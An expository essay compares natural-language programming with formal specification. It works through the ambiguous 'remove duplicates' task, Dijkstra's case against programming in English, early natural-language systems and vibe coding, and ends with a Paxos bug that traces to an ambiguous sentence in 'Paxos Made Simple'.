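# Natural-Language Programming and Formal Specification as Ways to Convey Human Intent

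## Intent, instructions and specifications

Natural-language programming means getting a machine to carry out a task by describing it in ordinary language, such as English. Formal specification means stating what a program must do in a notation with fixed rules of meaning, so that a machine can check the program against that statement. For decades, most computer scientists thought ordinary language was too ambiguous to program with. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible text, have reopened the question. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) points to OpenAI's Codex, which in 2021 could already turn an English description into grammatically valid code. Programmers used the early tools to finish a line or a short block, and read each suggestion before accepting it. Current tools write, test and debug whole features.

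Intent is what a person wants a program to do, including wishes the person has not yet put into words. A program is a set of instructions that a computer can execute, and it determines how the work gets done. A specification is a statement of what the program must do, but it leaves open how to do it. For example, "The list must come out in ascending order" is a specification that dozens of different sorting programs satisfy. Many specifications are written in prose, so a person has to judge whether a program meets them. A formal specification allows that judgement to be made mechanically. The smallest kind is a test, which pairs one input with its expected output.

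Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches what the person meant. The software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product? Machines can do much of the verification, but validation is harder to automate because, as Lahiri points out, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

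### One request, two readings

The request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" can mean two things. If the list is [1,2,3,2,4], someone who wants one copy of each number expects [1,2,3,4], while someone who wants only the numbers that never repeat expects [1,3,4]. The second meaning is less common, but a shop that wants to write to customers who have ordered exactly once would need it.

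The example comes from HumanEval, a popular set of Python exercises for measuring how well models write code. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, noticed that the description of this exercise left both readings open, although its author wanted [1,3,4]. Lahiri gives the following as a typical model's answer:

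```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The first line names the program and its input. In the second, `dict.fromkeys` goes through the numbers in order and enters each one in a table that can hold any entry only once, so the second 2 adds nothing. `list` then turns the entries back into a list, giving [1,2,3,4]. The code is short and runs, and many experienced Python programmers would write the same. It is wrong only for a person who intended the other meaning, and nothing in the code would alert that person.

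A postcondition would. A postcondition is a formal statement that must be true of a program's result. Lahiri writes one for the less common reading in two lines, each of which begins with `assert`, a Python instruction that stops the program with an error if the condition after it is false. Here is the first:

```python
assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

In words: every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list. The model's program fails here, since its result contains a 2 and the original list has two of them. The second line covers the opposite mistake:

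```python
assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

Every number that occurs exactly once in the original list must appear in the result. Without this rule, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains no number that breaks the first rule.

Together the two lines exclude the wrong reading, but they still allow more than one answer. Both [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] pass, because neither line restricts the order of the result or how many times an item may appear in it. Anyone who cares about order has to specify it. Models can help write postconditions. When Endres and colleagues had GPT-4 write them for this exercise, it produced one for each reading, and the programmer could then choose between them. However, the one for the common reading was weak because it only compared how many different numbers the input and the output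 contain. A program that returned [1,2,3,2,4] unchanged would satisfy it.

Even "keep one copy" leaves open which copy to keep. *DeleteDuplicates*, the documentation page for a built-in Wolfram Language command, specifies that the first occurrence of each element stays. Common Lisp, an older programming language, has a command with almost the same name that keeps the last occurrence. *Remove-duplicates*, a manual page for ACL2, a theorem prover built on Common Lisp, gives the result for exactly this list as (1 3 2 4). Neither command is ambiguous, because each has a definition that anyone can look up, but the English phrase "remove duplicates" has no such definition.

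People had trouble with this request long before language models did. In *Removing dupes from a list*, a message to the Python mailing list, Wells (2002) corrected a function that Wells had posted earlier that day. Wells had wanted to keep one copy of each item, but the function dropped every copy of anything that occurred more than once. Wells found the mistake by looking at what the code did, and called the output the wrong answer. This is a single anecdote, but it fits Lahiri's remark that the "intent gap" between what a person means and what a program does has always been part of software engineering.

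### From tests to generated code

Formality comes in degrees. Lahiri sets out four, and the duplicates example can follow them most of the way up.

Tests take the least effort to write. "For [1,2,3,2,4], return [1,3,4]" is one line that a person with no training can read, and it is enough to rule out the model's program above. But it covers only that list, so a program that always returned [1,3,4] would pass. To distinguish the two readings, a test also needs a list with repeats, because a list without them, such as [5,6,7], gives the same output under both.

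Code contracts, such as the two `assert` lines, are conditions that the computer checks while the program runs. They apply to every list the program processes, including lists nobody thought to test. But they catch a fault only when it occurs, which may be while a customer is using the program, and the checking takes time. Here `numbers.count` rereads the whole list for each item, so on a list of 10,000 different numbers the first line alone needs about 100 million comparisons, far more work than removing the duplicates. Tests and code contracts are both practical in that they work in mainstream languages such as Python and Java.

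Logical contracts are specifications for which software can prove, before the code runs, that it satisfies them for all possible inputs. They need a language designed for the purpose, such as Dafny, F\* or Verus. For the less common reading, the contract would be something like "for every integer x, x is in the result exactly when x occurs once in the input". A program verifier then searches for a mathematical proof that the code satisfies this contract for every possible list. The disadvantages are that the specification is more elaborate and that automatic provers do not always find a proof. A proof also shows only that the code satisfies the contract, which may not match what the user intended. If the contract expressed the common reading, a verifier could prove that a program returning [1,2,3,4] is correct, and the shop would still write to the wrong customers.

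The last degree is a domain-specific language, a notation for one narrow kind of task in which the specification is so complete that software generates the code from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system that uses language models to translate the English documents defining network protocols into a notation for data formats. A compiler then produces parsers (programs that read incoming data) from the notation, with a proof of correctness. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. A similar notation for lists might have one command that keeps a single copy of each repeated number and another that drops every repeated number, so anyone making the request would have to choose between them. The proof covers only the step from notation to code. If the translation from English is wrong, the compiler will build the wrong parser, so 3DGen generates tests to check the translation as it goes.

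Lahiri presents the four levels as complementary. The duplicates example supports this, since anyone unsure about the two `assert` lines can check whether they hold for [1,2,3,2,4] and [1,3,4]. Lahiri calls for investment in this kind of research and acknowledges that most of the results so far come from benchmark problems. The classification does not depend on those results. A machine cannot tell by itself which list the person wanted at any of the four levels.

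### How a model turns a prompt into code

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train a language model on billions or trillions of examples and then refine it, in the case of code often by rewarding answers that a machine can verify. When a user types a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the program is complete. A setting called temperature governs how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. Because of these picks, the same prompt can give different programs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a second run may merely rename a variable or may use an entirely different algorithm. The output can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. In an experiment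 described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an open model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". They differed because the server handles requests in batches, the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and the rounding errors change with the order. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. Some models, including GPT-5, do not offer a temperature setting, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

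This variation matters less than it may seem, because two programs can differ in every line and still do the same thing. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, at temperature 0, wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the code in each experiment. Every version was correct, and the differences were in names, layout and comments. In the duplicates example, the prompt does not specify which result is wanted, so even a perfectly repeatable model could return [1,2,3,4] every time to a person who wanted [1,3,4]. According to Lahiri, a human developer fills such a gap from knowledge of the field or by talking to the client, while a model fills it from statistical patterns in its training data.

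### Vibe coding

How much this matters depends on whether anyone looks at the result, and in one popular way of working with models, the programmer does not read the code. On 2 February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described this practice on the social network X and named it "vibe coding". The programmer was to "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy dictated his requests aloud, even asking for half as much padding on a sidebar because he was too lazy to find the setting. He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back into the tool without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was not too bad for "throwaway weekend projects".

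The term "vibe coding" spread quickly and its meaning loosened. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) made the first empirical study of the practice, using about eight and a half hours of video of programmers thinking aloud as they worked. They counted as vibe coding whatever the programmers called by that name. The programmers were more careful than Karpathy described in his post. They scanned the generated code, tried out the application and sometimes edited by hand, and their prompts mixed vague wishes with detailed technical instructions. The sample was five videos, all of people who could program, so the study provides little evidence about users who cannot read code.

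*Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, uses the term in its narrower sense, in which the user tells a model what to build, tries it out and asks for changes without looking at the code. It distinguishes these users from programmers who let a model write everything but still review the code and care about its structure. Both groups may use coding agents, which are language models that write, run and change code over many steps by themselves. The sense relevant to intent is close to Fowler's and means building software by describing it to a language model and accepting the code with little or no reading.

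Someone who asks for duplicates to be removed this way never sees `dict.fromkeys` and has written no test or postcondition. Their only remaining check is to use the program and notice if a 2 is still there. That may be enough for a weekend project. Whether it is enough for more serious work depends on whether ordinary language can convey intent precisely enough for a machine to act on it, and on what people lose if they never write down anything more formal.

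## Dijkstra's argument against programming in natural language

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that people would lose a great deal by programming in natural language. His 1979 essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, first circulated as manuscript EWD667, was aimed at colleagues who wanted to instruct computers in English or Dutch. They disliked how much care programming took, and that a computer would carry out an instruction even when it contained an obvious mistake. They argued that a machine that understood ordinary language would take over more of the work. Dijkstra agreed that such a machine would have to be much more complicated, but he doubted that it would make life simpler for its users.

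His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. An interface between a person and a machine does more than divide a fixed amount of work between them. Communicating across it is work too, and a change of interface can increase the work on both sides.
2. Mathematics got stuck while mathematicians relied on words and pictures, and it advanced when they designed symbols.
3. Formal texts exclude a great deal of nonsense with a few simple rules. In ordinary language people can hardly avoid that nonsense, and they often fail to notice it.
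4. Therefore, machines that people program in their native tongues would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

The conclusion does not follow strictly from the premises, and Dijkstra did not pretend that it did. He called it a gut feeling.

In the duplicates example, someone who asks a machine in English to remove duplicates writes less than someone who programs it, but then has to find out which duplicates the machine removed. Programmers had learned from experience to prefer what Dijkstra called "narrow interfaces", which allow only a few kinds of message, each with a fixed meaning, whereas English is about as wide as an interface can be.

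### Notation as an aid to thought

In the essay, Dijkstra worries about nonsense, not ambiguity, and never uses the word "ambiguous". A sentence can be nonsense even if it has only one reading. For example, this sentence is unambiguous and sounds reasonable: "If a shop cuts a price by 20 percent and later raises it by 20 percent, the price is back where it started." But if the original price is *p*, the final price is *p* × 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96*p*, which is 4 percent lower. Once the claim is written this way, anyone who can multiply decimals can find the mistake without thinking about shops.

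For Dijkstra, the virtue of formal texts was roughly that a step is legitimate if it obeys a few simple rules, so a person can check it without asking whether the whole text sounds right. He considered notation a privilege rather than a burden because it lets school children do what once took a genius. The "naturalness" of our native tongues, he wrote, is the ease with which we use them to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

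He also imagined a world in which people had only ever had their native language for communicating with computers. He guessed that computer science would then consist mainly of attempts to move from that language to a well-defined formal system, and that doing this well enough might take a few thousand years.

If Dijkstra is right about this, better language understanding would not be enough to answer his argument. Even if a machine picked the intended reading of every sentence, its user would still miss out on the thinking people do when they write in a notation.

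### The earlier case for English

Programmers had been arguing about this for more than a decade. Cobol, a business programming language that grew out of a US Defense Department initiative around 1960, already used English words. In his note *Programming a computer in English* (1990), John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp, calls Cobol a partial response to the wish to program in English and compares the result to "a tank controlled by reins and spurs".

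Jean Sammet, who had helped design Cobol, wanted people to be able to program in English, or in whatever natural language they spoke. She made what she called a personal plea for this in *The use of English as a programming language*, a talk published in March 1966. Mark Halpern, who worked at the aerospace company Lockheed, also argued for natural-language programming at a conference that November, in *Foundations of the case for natural-language programming* (1966). In the version he published the next year, he rejected the simple contrast between sloppy natural language and precise formal language, and doubted that a notation modelled on mathematics would solve any urgent problem in practical programming. But he also accused his own side of repeating invalid ideas.

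In 1972, I. D. Hill replied to enthusiasts for natural-language programming with everyday English instructions that go wrong when followed literally. A familiar example of the kind is "Lather, rinse, repeat" on a shampoo bottle, which doesn't include a point at which to stop. People cope because they know what washing hair is for. Computers in 1972 had no such knowledge, so Hill's objection was strong at the time. It differs from Dijkstra's, however, because a machine with enough common sense would interpret such instructions correctly.

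### The Natural Language Computer

Around the time Dijkstra's essay appeared in print, Biermann and Ballard at Duke University had a system that people could try. *Toward Natural Language Computation* (1980) describes this system, the Natural Language Computer (NLC), which worked on tables of numbers. The user typed a command such as "Add row 1 to row 2", and NLC immediately carried it out on a table on screen and marked the changed entries. If the wrong entries had changed, the user could type "backup" and rephrase the command. The user could also name a series of commands and then use that name as a new verb.

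Biermann and Ballard knew Dijkstra's manuscript and set out to answer three objections to natural-language programming. One was that users would have to learn a huge set of rules about which sentences the machine accepted, and so would work harder than with an ordinary programming language. The other two were that English is vague and ambiguous, and that it is wordy. They did not address the claim that notation helps people think.

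To meet the objection about rules, NLC had only two. Every sentence had to begin with an imperative verb, and it could refer only to things on the screen, such as rows, columns and entries, so users could not ask about airline seats or passengers. Within those limits NLC was fairly flexible, and accepted 55 ways of asking it to double the first row of a table, including "Divide row 1 by 0.5". It was also brittle. It rejected requests that began with "please", and it could process "Double each entry in the first column" but not "Double the first entry in each column".

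For the trial, in April 1979, the researchers paid 23 students from a first programming course, and each worked alone at the terminal. The students typically spent 35 minutes on a tutorial, 15 on exercises and 50 on a problem of the kind they might get in the course. While working on the problems they typed 1,581 sentences, and NLC processed 81 percent of them immediately and correctly. Gaps in the system caused about half of the roughly 300 failures, and the students' mistakes caused the other half. Only eight of the words the students typed were missing from NLC's vocabulary of just over 300. *An Experimental Study of Natural Language Programming* (Biermann, Ballard and Sigmon, 1983) gives the full report. *Interactive Natural Language Problem Solving*, by Biermann, Rodman and colleagues, says the students were "quite satisfied" with the system.

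Processing 81 percent of sentences was impressive for 1979, but a program of many sentences would be much less likely to get through without a rejection. Biermann and Ballard print a twelve-sentence English program for a standard operation on tables. If each sentence failed independently at the trial's rate, a program of that length would get through without a rejection about 8 percent of the time. The students could tolerate this because they saw each failure at once and retyped the sentence. The 81 percent figure also measures only how often NLC could process English, so it doesn't show whether English took less effort than PL/C, the language taught in the students' course, which they also used to attempt the same problems.

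NLC's success partly supports Dijkstra's argument, because NLC could not have worked without the two rules, which made English a much narrower interface.

### What language models have refuted

Language models need neither rule. A person can say please, mention airline seats and leave out half the details, and current tools will often still return working software. So Dijkstra was wrong to suspect that such machines could hardly be built. In his defence, they were arguably very difficult to make, since more than forty years passed between his essay and the first models that could reliably turn an English description into valid code. But that difficulty falls on the companies that build the models rather than on their users.

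Dijkstra's guess about a few thousand years concerned a world without formal languages, but language models were developed in a world that already had them. People wrote the software that trains and runs these models in ordinary programming languages. When a user asks for a program, the model writes it in Python or something similar and a conventional computer runs the result, so the narrow interface is still in use, with a model between it and the user.

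The existence of machines that can be programmed in natural language also shows little about how hard they are to use well. Dijkstra had only a gut feeling that they would be as hard to build as to use, so he could be wrong about the difficulty of building them and still be right about the difficulty of using them.

### The total work

In *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar divides the work of using an interface into four parts: stating the intent, interpreting it, verifying that it was understood, and clearing up ambiguities. Language models have taken over most of the interpreting, but the person still has to do much of the other three, and Dijkstra's premise is about the total work across all four.

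The closest thing to a measurement comes from databases, where researchers compared English with SQL, a formal language for querying databases. English is appealing because it can be briefer. In a database of a business school's graduates, a user could type "how many alumni have no donations?" and get the answer, 3,679. The same question took six lines of SQL.

The results were less clear than the example. Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues (1983), in *Natural Language for Database Queries*, review the early experiments. In one, people asked roughly as many valid questions in SQL as in English. In another, people using a simulated system formulated their questions faster in SQL. In a city planning department, an English system successfully completed 513 of 788 questions (65 percent) over a year. The laboratory study by Vassiliou and colleagues found "some promise" for English under certain conditions.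 *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, which covered 87 tasks and 1,081 queries, found that SQL did better on various measures but English took less effort.

Less effort for a worse result does not settle the matter, because the studies would need to compare how much effort each group needed to reach the same result. They also probably overstate the effort English requires today, because users of a system that fails on a third of the questions have to do a lot of rephrasing that they would not need to do with a modern model.

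Language models have most changed the position of people who cannot program. Without the option of using English, they would need months to learn programming, so English surely saves them work on a small tool that nobody depends on. For software that has to be right, whether it saves work depends on how much checking the person does. The programmers Sarkar and Drosos observed still did a fair amount of checking, which reduces the saving. Karpathy's way of working is quick partly because he skipped the checking. However, some of the work of describing what a program should do is not new, since, as the engineer Marc Brooker says in reply to Dijkstra, programs have always begun in prose.

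So language models have made Dijkstra's claim about total effort false for some tasks, and for others it is still open.

### Nonsense that goes unnoticed

To show that English can be precise, Biermann and Ballard offer the command "Square the sixth positive entry in matrix M". They see no vagueness in it, and think English is as precise as its user wants it to be. But suppose that M is this table:

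| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

The sixth positive entry is 6 if you count along the rows and 8 if you count down the columns. A programmer who writes the search as a pair of loops has to put one inside the other, which decides the order. Someone who writes the English sentence can easily overlook the need to choose an order. NLC had a good remedy, since the user would see which number had changed, but this works only when the data fit on a screen and the user already knows what the right answer looks like.

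People also leave out whole steps. In *Natural language programming*, Miller (1981) asked 14 college students who had never used a computer to write English instructions for a fellow file clerk. They had six problems and three files of employee records. Together, the students omitted one step on each of the two easiest problems and 13 on the third. For the fourth, they had to explain how to find technicians who earned at least 6 dollars an hour, and also unmarried employees who earned less. This involved all three files, one of which was sorted by employee number instead of name, and the students omitted 54 steps, almost four per person. On a problem about working out wages, some left out the instruction to multiply hours by hourly pay.

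The students did not seem to notice the steps they had omitted. They told the experimenter that the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation, and they hardly revised what they had written. Miller considers whether they had complete solutions in mind but expressed them badly, or never worked out complete solutions. Dijkstra would have expected the latter, and Miller points to some anecdotal evidence for it. But Miller had no comparison group writing in a formal notation, so the experiment cannot show that notation would have helped. Novices using a programming language might have omitted the same steps and only found out sooner.

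Finding mistakes sooner is an advantage, and Dijkstra thought it a significant improvement that many silly mistakes in a programming language led to an error message instead of a wrong answer. But formal notation catches only some mistakes. Wells's faulty function for removing duplicates, for instance, was legal Python. Dijkstra described the computer as a faithful slave that would still carry out nonsensical instructions.

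People can also program with familiar English words without being badly misled by them. In *Should We Leverage Natural-Language Knowledge?*, Bruckman and Edwards (1999) examined everything 16 children typed in an online world with an English-like programming language. The children entered 35,047 commands and made 2,970 errors of all kinds, about one in twelve. Some errors came from treating the language as if it were English, such as guessing that an ordinary word would work as a command. Bruckman and Edwards judged the rate of these English-related errors acceptable. Because the children were still using a programming language, the study is better evidence for familiar words than for free prose.

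A language model can point out that a request contradicts itself, which is close to the "more sensible machinery" that Dijkstra's opponents hoped for. But, as happened with "remove duplicates", it can also turn a muddled request into code that runs, so the user gets a plausible program where a programming language might have given an error message. A model's skill at producing code from English is therefore no evidence against Dijkstra's claim about undetected nonsense, and may make the nonsense harder to spot.

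### The history of mathematics

Dijkstra covers the history of mathematical notation in a single sentence. He claims that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, that algebra in the Muslim world died when it went back to prose after a timid attempt at symbols, and that modern civilization emerged thanks to the symbolisms of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Such a sweeping causal claim needs evidence, but he gives none that notation, rather than printing, universities or money, made the difference.

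The strong version of the premise, that mathematics in prose has to come to a halt, has obvious counterexamples. Euclid proved in words that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Italian mathematicians solved the cubic equation in the first half of the sixteenth century, before Vieta introduced his letters for known and unknown quantities, and Tartaglia passed the solution on to Cardano in the form of a poem. But these were some of the best mathematicians of their time. A student with modern symbols can follow the derivation of the cubic solution in about a page, which is what Dijkstra meant about school children and genius. The history supports the more modest claim that symbols make hard reasoning available to many more people.

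Mathematicians also never gave up prose. A typical published proof explains in words what to assume and why one step leads to the next, and uses symbols for the parts that need calculation. This works because the readers are experts, who can fill small gaps and write to the author about large ones. The practice is evidence that precise thinking need not be formal throughout, but it gives little support to doing without notation altogether.

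Biermann and Ballard favored the same mixture. They admitted that a complicated arithmetic expression is long and unreadable in English, and proposed that a natural-language system accept the formula instead.

### Haldar's reply

Haldar agrees "completely" with Dijkstra about the advantages of formal notation but still thinks that vibe coding is a net benefit. In his view, Dijkstra was rightly concerned with correctness in the early days of computing, when people were writing sorting algorithms, compilers and operating systems. Those layers are now fairly settled, and most programmers today build applications on top of them. For a social media app or a company's internal software, it is often unclear what "correct" would mean. Product managers describe what they want in ordinary language, engineers build something, and the two groups discuss and revise it until they like it. Haldar points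 out that if correctness were clear from the start, a manager could hand over a document and never speak to the engineers again. When people have to find out what they want by trying things, a tool that quickly produces and changes a working version is very useful.

This seems right about how people build applications, and it is a good reason not to demand a full formal specification at the start. But it does not fully answer Dijkstra. His essay does not mention sorting algorithms or operating systems, or limit its argument to them. If notation helps people think, it should also help them think about billing rules.

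Applications also have many parts with right answers. Even in a social media app, where nobody knows in advance what the best feed looks like, a private message must stay private. A customer who pays once should be charged once. The shop is running an ordinary business application, and [1,2,3,4] is the wrong list because the shop wants to write only to customers who have ordered exactly once.

In Haldar's account of the old process, managers could get away with imprecise documents because the engineers who turned them into code asked about the gaps they found. With vibe coding, a model writes the code. If the model does not ask about the gaps, there may be nobody left who has thought the request through in detail.

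Haldar adds that the lower layers became reliable largely without formal proofs. He takes this point from the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who credited thorough reviews and lots of testing. It is a fair objection to the view that only proof can make software reliable. But the engineers who built those layers wrote them in formal languages and read each other's code, and someone who vibe codes in the strict sense does neither.

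Haldar accepts that imprecision has drawbacks but thinks they are acceptable for applications. Don Syme, a programming language designer, questions whether imprecision is always a drawback and replies to Dijkstra that it is often useful.

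## Ambiguity, omission and useful generality

Syme set out his view in two blog posts in August and September 2025, which his research group, GitHub Next, has summarised. In *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, Syme (2025) writes that "what we call ambiguity is often genuinely useful generality". Someone who asks for a taxi to the station doesn't care which taxi comes, and a request for one particular taxi would be worse. How often Syme is right depends on what "ambiguity" means, and people use the word in several ways.

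According to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted on his blog, the hard part of programming since the days of punched cards has been turning human thinking, with its "wooliness", ambiguity and contradictions, into something logically precise. That seems right, but woolly, ambiguous and contradictory instructions each need a different remedy, and some open instructions need none.

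### Five kinds of imprecision

Suppose the shop from the duplicates example gives a programmer, or a language model, a series of one-line instructions.

An instruction is ambiguous when its wording has two or more definite readings. For example, "Email the customers who ordered in March and April" could mean the customers who ordered in both months or everyone who ordered in either. Choosing one reading resolves the ambiguity, and one test can record the choice by specifying whether a customer who ordered only in March gets the email.

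Some ambiguities are harder to spot. *The Writings of Leslie Lamport*, a computer scientist's annotated list of his own papers, discusses the requirement that it should be possible for the user of a cash machine to withdraw money. Taken literally, this asks only that some course of events could lead to the money coming out. Lamport notes that a medium-sized meteorite could make that happen, even for a person without an account. The bank wants a guarantee that a user who presses the right buttons will receive the money. Even this version needs more work, since it would also oblige the machine to pay someone whose account is empty.

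The instruction "Flag unusually large orders" is vague because "unusually large" has a clear enough meaning but no sharp boundary. In a shop where most orders come to about 30 euros, an order for 10,000 is unusually large and an order for 35 is not, but the meaning of the phrase doesn't determine whether an order for 120 is. Setting a threshold, such as 200 euros, removes the vagueness. Any threshold will be a little arbitrary, so it is sometimes better to leave borderline cases to a person.

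The instruction "After each sale, email the customer a receipt" omits the case of customers who gave no email address. The program will still do something in that case, perhaps skipping the receipt, crashing or blocking the sale. One more rule would fix the omission, but somebody has to think of the case first, and rereading the instruction is little help when every word in it is clear. The students who wrote directions for a file clerk in Miller's experiment left out dozens of steps in this way without noticing.

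Ambiguity, vagueness and omission are forms of underspecification, meaning that they leave open more than one behaviour, whereas a contradiction leaves no behaviour that would satisfy the instruction. A shop's instruction to "show all of a customer's orders on one page, with at most 20 orders to a page" becomes a contradiction as soon as a customer has 21 orders. The shop has to drop one demand or decide which matters more, but nobody may notice the problem until a customer places a twenty-first order.

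Useful generality is openness that a person wants because any of the permitted behaviours will do. For example, a shop may ask a program to "give each order a number that no other order has" and be happy with any numbering scheme that does so. The instruction doesn't need to be more specific, and a stricter one could do harm. If the shop insisted on consecutive numbers, two tills could no longer issue numbers independently.

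Bertrand Meyer lists more faults in prose specifications, but these five kinds are enough to compare the best arguments for Dijkstra's side and Syme's.

### How computers agree on a value

Paxos is a good test of whether a careful writer can avoid the faults in the shop's short, casual instructions. It is a method for getting several computers to agree on a single value even though messages between them may arrive late or never, and any computer may stop and restart. Harvard's *Paxos*, a set of lecture notes from 2026, calls it arguably the most important algorithm in distributed systems.

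Lamport invented the Paxos algorithm and first presented it as a story about a Greek parliament, which many readers found hard to follow. At a conference in 2001, he got tired of hearing how difficult the algorithm was, explained it aloud to a couple of people, and wrote down the explanation when he got home. The entire abstract of *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) reads: "The Paxos algorithm, when presented in plain English, is very simple." The paper contains no formula more complicated than n1 > n2.

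A bank might use Paxos to keep copies of its accounts on several servers, so that it can carry on when one fails. The servers must all execute the same commands in the same order, so they have to agree on which command is, say, the 135th. If some servers execute a withdrawal at that point and others execute something else, the copies will no longer match.

Paxos uses a group of computers, called acceptors, to choose a value. Letting one computer decide would be easier, but everything would stop if it failed. Other computers, called proposers, send the acceptors numbered proposals, and a value is chosen once a majority of acceptors have accepted the same proposal. Any two majorities share at least one acceptor. With acceptors A, B and C, for example, the majority of A and B shares B with the majority of B and C. So a proposer that contacts any majority should reach at least one acceptor that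 has accepted any value already chosen.

In everyday English, "accepted" and "chosen" mean almost the same thing, but in Paxos a single acceptor can accept a value that the group never chooses. The Paper Trail's *On some subtleties of Paxos* (2012) says that nearly every major description explains this badly.

Each proposal goes through two phases:

1. **Prepare.** The proposer picks a number n and sends "prepare n" to a majority of the acceptors. An acceptor that has not already answered a request with a higher number promises to accept no more proposals numbered below n. It also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted so far, if there is one.
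2. **Accept.** When a majority have answered, the proposer asks acceptors to accept a value under the number n. If any of the answers reported an earlier proposal, the proposer must use the value from the highest-numbered one. Otherwise it can use any value it likes.

### How the group can lose a chosen value

Brooker's 2021 blog post *The Bug in Paxos Made Simple* reproduces a nine-step sequence from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The sequence involves three acceptors, A, B and C, and two proposers, P1 and P2. "100:b" means the value b, proposed under the number 100. The last three columns show each acceptor's state after the step.

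| Step | Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 sends "prepare 1" to A and B | – | – | – |
| 2 | A and B promise to accept nothing below 1 | promised 1 | promised 1 | – |
| 3 | P1 receives both answers, then becomes very slow | promised 1 | promised 1 | – |
| 4 | P2 sends "prepare 100" to A and B | promised 1 | promised 1 | – |
| 5 | A and B promise to accept nothing below 100 | promised 100 | promised 100 | – |
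| 6 | P2 receives both answers, picks b and sends "accept 100:b" to B and C | promised 100 | promised 100 | – |
| 7 | B and C accept | promised 100 | promised 100, accepted 100:b | accepted 100:b |
| 8 | P1 wakes up, picks a and sends "accept 1:a" to B and C | promised 100 | promised 100, accepted 100:b | accepted 100:b |
| 9 | B refuses because of its promise, but C has promised nothing and accepts | promised 100 | promised 100, accepted 100:b | accepted 1:a |

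At step 7 the group has chosen b, because two of the three acceptors have accepted it. After step 9 only B has any record of it.

Suppose a third proposer now sends "prepare 200" to A and C, which form a majority. A has nothing to report, and C reports 1:a. The third proposer therefore has to propose a. A and C accept it, so the group has now chosen both a and b. A bank server that learned the result after step 7 would execute b, and one that learned it later would execute a. This violates one of the three safety requirements in Lamport's paper, that only a single value is chosen.

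### Two passages and two repairs

The fault comes from the way two passages in the paper combine. In one, Lamport writes that once a majority of acceptors have answered a proposer's prepare request, the proposer sends its accept requests "to each of those acceptors". In the trace, A and B answered both proposers, but both proposers sent their accept requests to B and C, which appears to break this rule. Earlier in the paper, however, Lamport remarks in parentheses that the acceptors sent the accept requests need not be the ones that answered the prepare request, so a careful reader has good reason to think that steps 6 and 8 are allowed.

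In the other passage, an acceptor accepts a proposal unless it has already responded to a prepare request with a higher number. C never received a prepare request, so this rule lets it accept proposal 1 even after accepting proposal 100.

Fixing either passage is enough. If proposers always send accept requests to the acceptors that answered them, P2 sends 100:b to A and B. When P1 resumes and sends them 1:a, both reject it. Brooker notes that this makes the algorithm somewhat less robust. If A failed just after answering, for example, P2 could not replace it with C and would have to start again with a new number.

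The alternative repair comes from Michael Deardeuff, an engineer at Amazon, who answered the question on Stack Overflow and had told Brooker about the problem. When an acceptor accepts a proposal, it should also promise to accept nothing with a lower number. C would then refuse 1:a in step 9. The Harvard notes use this version, with accept requests going to every server. A short program on another Harvard page puts the repair in one line:

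```
n_l := n_a := n
```

The line sets two variables to n: `n_a`, the number of the proposal that the acceptor has accepted, and `n_l`, the number below which it will accept nothing. A programmer could still forget to write `n_l`, but the line has only one meaning.

Brooker later commented with a different diagnosis, that acceptors store the highest-numbered proposal they have accepted, not the last one. Lamport's paper states this. Under this rule, C would accept 1:a in step 9 but keep 100:b on record, and the third proposer would learn about b. The person who posted the trace even defined the record by this rule, but then listed C with 1:a. The slip is easy to make because the latest proposal is usually also the highest-numbered.

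### An expert author and expert readers

Brooker's post grew out of an exercise with P, a language for modelling distributed systems. He implemented Paxos as he read the paper and ran a model checker, a program that tries many possible orders of events and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. The model checker found the fault, which shows that a machine can catch such a misreading. But Deardeuff had originally discovered the fault, and Brooker had knowingly left it in to test the tool.

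Lamport acknowledges the problem in his notes on the paper, where he writes that Deardeuff told him in 2015 that one sentence was ambiguous and that the wrong interpretation led to an incorrect algorithm. Deardeuff had found a number of programs on GitHub that implemented the incorrect version. Lamport refuses to fix the sentence or reveal which one it is, so he may not locate the fault where Brooker does. He concludes that "prose is not the way to precisely describe algorithms", and he tells people to work from the precise description in his original paper.

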